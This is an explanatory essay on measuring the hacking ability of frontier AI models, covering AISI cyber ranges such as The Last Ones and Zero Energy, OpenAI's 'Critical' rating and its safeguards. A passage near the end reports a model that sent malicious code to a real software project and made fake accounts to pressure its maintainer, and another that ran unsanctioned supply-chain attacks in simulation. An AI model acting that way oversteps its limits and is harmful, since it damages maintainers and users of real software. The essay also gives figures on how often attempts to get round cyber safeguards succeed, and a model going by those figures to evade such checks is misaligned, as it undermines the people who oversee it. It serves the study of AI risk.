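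Contamination is a growing problem too. Nearly half of Cybench's tasks appeared after the training cutoffs of seven of the eight models originally tested. But models trained in 2026 could have seen any of the tasks in training, because the tasks and their solutions have been public for years.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has its own set of puzzles at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate for Anthropic's model at that level. There was reason to move on even though these puzzles could still separate the leading models. Each puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real attack can require dozens of steps across many computers. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that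 puzzles rarely include the monitoring that a real attacker would have to avoid.

### The Last Ones: counting steps towards a full attack

AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses for a model to find. The best known is The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. An attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

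AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reach the end. The two can give very different impressions of progress. Suppose that a model has the same chance of success at every step and that one failure ends the run:

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
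| 99% | 27 | 72% |

Real models can retry, and some steps are harder than others, but the pattern is similar. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, never finished but averaged 16. Someone who looked only at completed attacks would have seen the ability appear suddenly, even though Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps on average. Step counts are therefore more useful to a developer that needs warning before a model crosses a safety threshold.

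It can also mislead, because the steps come in a fixed order. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Starting some runs beyond the office network would have tested that skill separately.

Neither range stayed difficult for long. A later report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, says that the newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. With only ten runs per version, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about 18% of the time if the two versions were equally good.

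Designers also have to restore a network completely between runs. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on what another model had already done to the same target. In a test, that would give the second model credit for the first one's work.

### Zero Energy: no planted way in

AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. To address this, it built Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a security firm, helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) checked the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices. Unlike in the earlier ranges, the designers did not deliberately leave a route for the model to find, so it had to discover a weakness they had missed.

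AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
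| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

The five hours in the headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol had come out only in July, and AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Zero Energy had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI had expected it to last much longer. Success rates were saturated from the start, although the two Astra models still differ clearly in time and cost. A range without a planted route is also harder to score in steps, because the designers don't know in advance which steps an attack will need. This means they lose some of the early warning that The Last Ones provided.

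The test conditions limit what the result shows. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is right for measuring ability, but it means the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the released models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords or other login details, but AISI says they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold.

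Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and Thesis9 notes that the small network, which had no cloud systems or real users, gave them less to search through but also fewer ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. That is fair for attacks on a network like this one, but the result doesn't show that the models would do as well against a company whose staff noticed them.

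### What the result adds to OpenAI's "Critical" rating

"Critical" is the top level for hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. Or, given only the goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from beginning to end.

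OpenAI acted on this definition well before AISI published its result. On 7 August, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused internal work with the model unless the work met stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the formal Critical rating on 2 September. OpenAI gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating in November and restricted the version with fewer refusals to approved security users, whom it still monitors.

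Those safeguards matter because the released model still has the underlying ability. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, so monitoring has to catch people who keep trying.

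AISI considers the Zero Energy result support for the rating, and in particular for the second route to it. The evidence is stronger for some parts of that definition than for others:

| Part of the definition | Evidence from Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Told only the goal | Strong, because the models worked without human help |
| A new kind of attack | Strong, because there was no planted route and the models did original security research |
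| From beginning to end | Weaker, because the setup error gave them a head start |
| Against a hardened target | Mixed, because the network had good automated controls but nobody responding |

The last part is the hardest to judge, because OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether a "hardened" target must have people defending it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. AISI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened".

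Irregular's scores on individual skills are another reason for caution. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. But on evasion, the skill that matters most when defenders are watching, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model.

A pass without defenders therefore doesn't prove that the models meet the whole definition, but it supports treating them as if they do. OpenAI acts when it can't rule the ability out, and there is little basis for ruling it out when a model can find its own way through a well-built network. Zero Energy also separated the models as a threshold test should. Both models rated Critical passed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, at High, failed. But three models from one company are a small sample, and AISI has not yet tested other developers'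 models on the range.

The result also matters to organisations that might be attacked. The NCSC urged them to reassess their resilience, and its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in leading models changes the risk for all of them.

### Adding defenders

AISI plans to test breaking in separately from moving around once inside. The next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point outside the network and another with an existing foothold. That will correct for the setup error, but it won't show whether a security team would have stopped the attack.

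In April 2026 AISI promised ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but in July it still listed active defenders among the features its ranges lacked. RAND also recommends including active defenders. One difficulty is the number of hours a human team would have to work. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time come to about 185 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's eleven runs come to about 470. The team would have to stay alert through most of that time without knowing when an attack would begin, and its skill and tiredness would affect the score.

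AI agents could act as the defenders instead, which would make the test cheaper and easier to repeat. But the score would depend on the defending model, so designers would have to keep that model fixed to compare results over time. It would be quicker for security staff to review the records of finished runs and mark when they would have noticed the intruder. This would probably make detection look too easy, because a model that expected defenders might behave more carefully.

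### Testing on real software

Real software changes constantly, so designers can collect new test material much faster than they can build a network. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a version of ExploitBench, a hacking test, that had been rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model scored 39.0%, compared with 100% on the original. Some of the difference may come from memorized answers and some from harder flaws. Testing an older model whose training ended before either set appeared would help separate the two causes.

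AISI staff and a range of leading models also spent two weeks searching a test copy of the institute's own research platform for configuration errors. They found and fixed several, including one that let malicious actors impersonate other users. This is direct evidence that models can find real problems, but it is a poor way to compare models over time because each problem disappears once someone fixes it. Finding a weakness with the owner's help is also easier than carrying out an attack.

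Realistic tests are risky when a model can reach the internet. In a July 2026 AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though AISI says no harm resulted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used language models to simulate the whole environment, which prevents such accidents but can't show whether an attack would work on real software.

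### Evidence from real attacks

Incident reports cover attacks on networks with real defenders, which ranges leave out. They arrive continuously and need no test designer, but they describe what attackers have already done, often with older or weaker models. On 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen such a rise since September.

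The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses used in these attacks were new. It attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The reports are good evidence that AI is making familiar attacks faster and cheaper, but they reveal little about whether Astra could carry out a new one. If OpenAI's safeguards work, incident data may never show what the model can do without them. These reports also come too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model, though the developer can use them afterwards to check whether its safeguards are working.

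### Classified testing in the United States

In July 2026, Constantin reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models, and that standards might appear within days. The deadline has since passed, but Constantin's report predates it and so doesn't show whether the process is working.

Classified tests would let agencies use flaws and defensive methods that they can't publish, and would make it harder for developers to train for the test. But secrecy would also make errors harder for outsiders to find, as it did with FrontierMath. Because AISI disclosed the setup error in Zero Energy, readers could see that the models had not broken in entirely from outside. A government could still publish the conditions of its secret tests, including the starting access, the defenders and the time allowed, without revealing the flaws.
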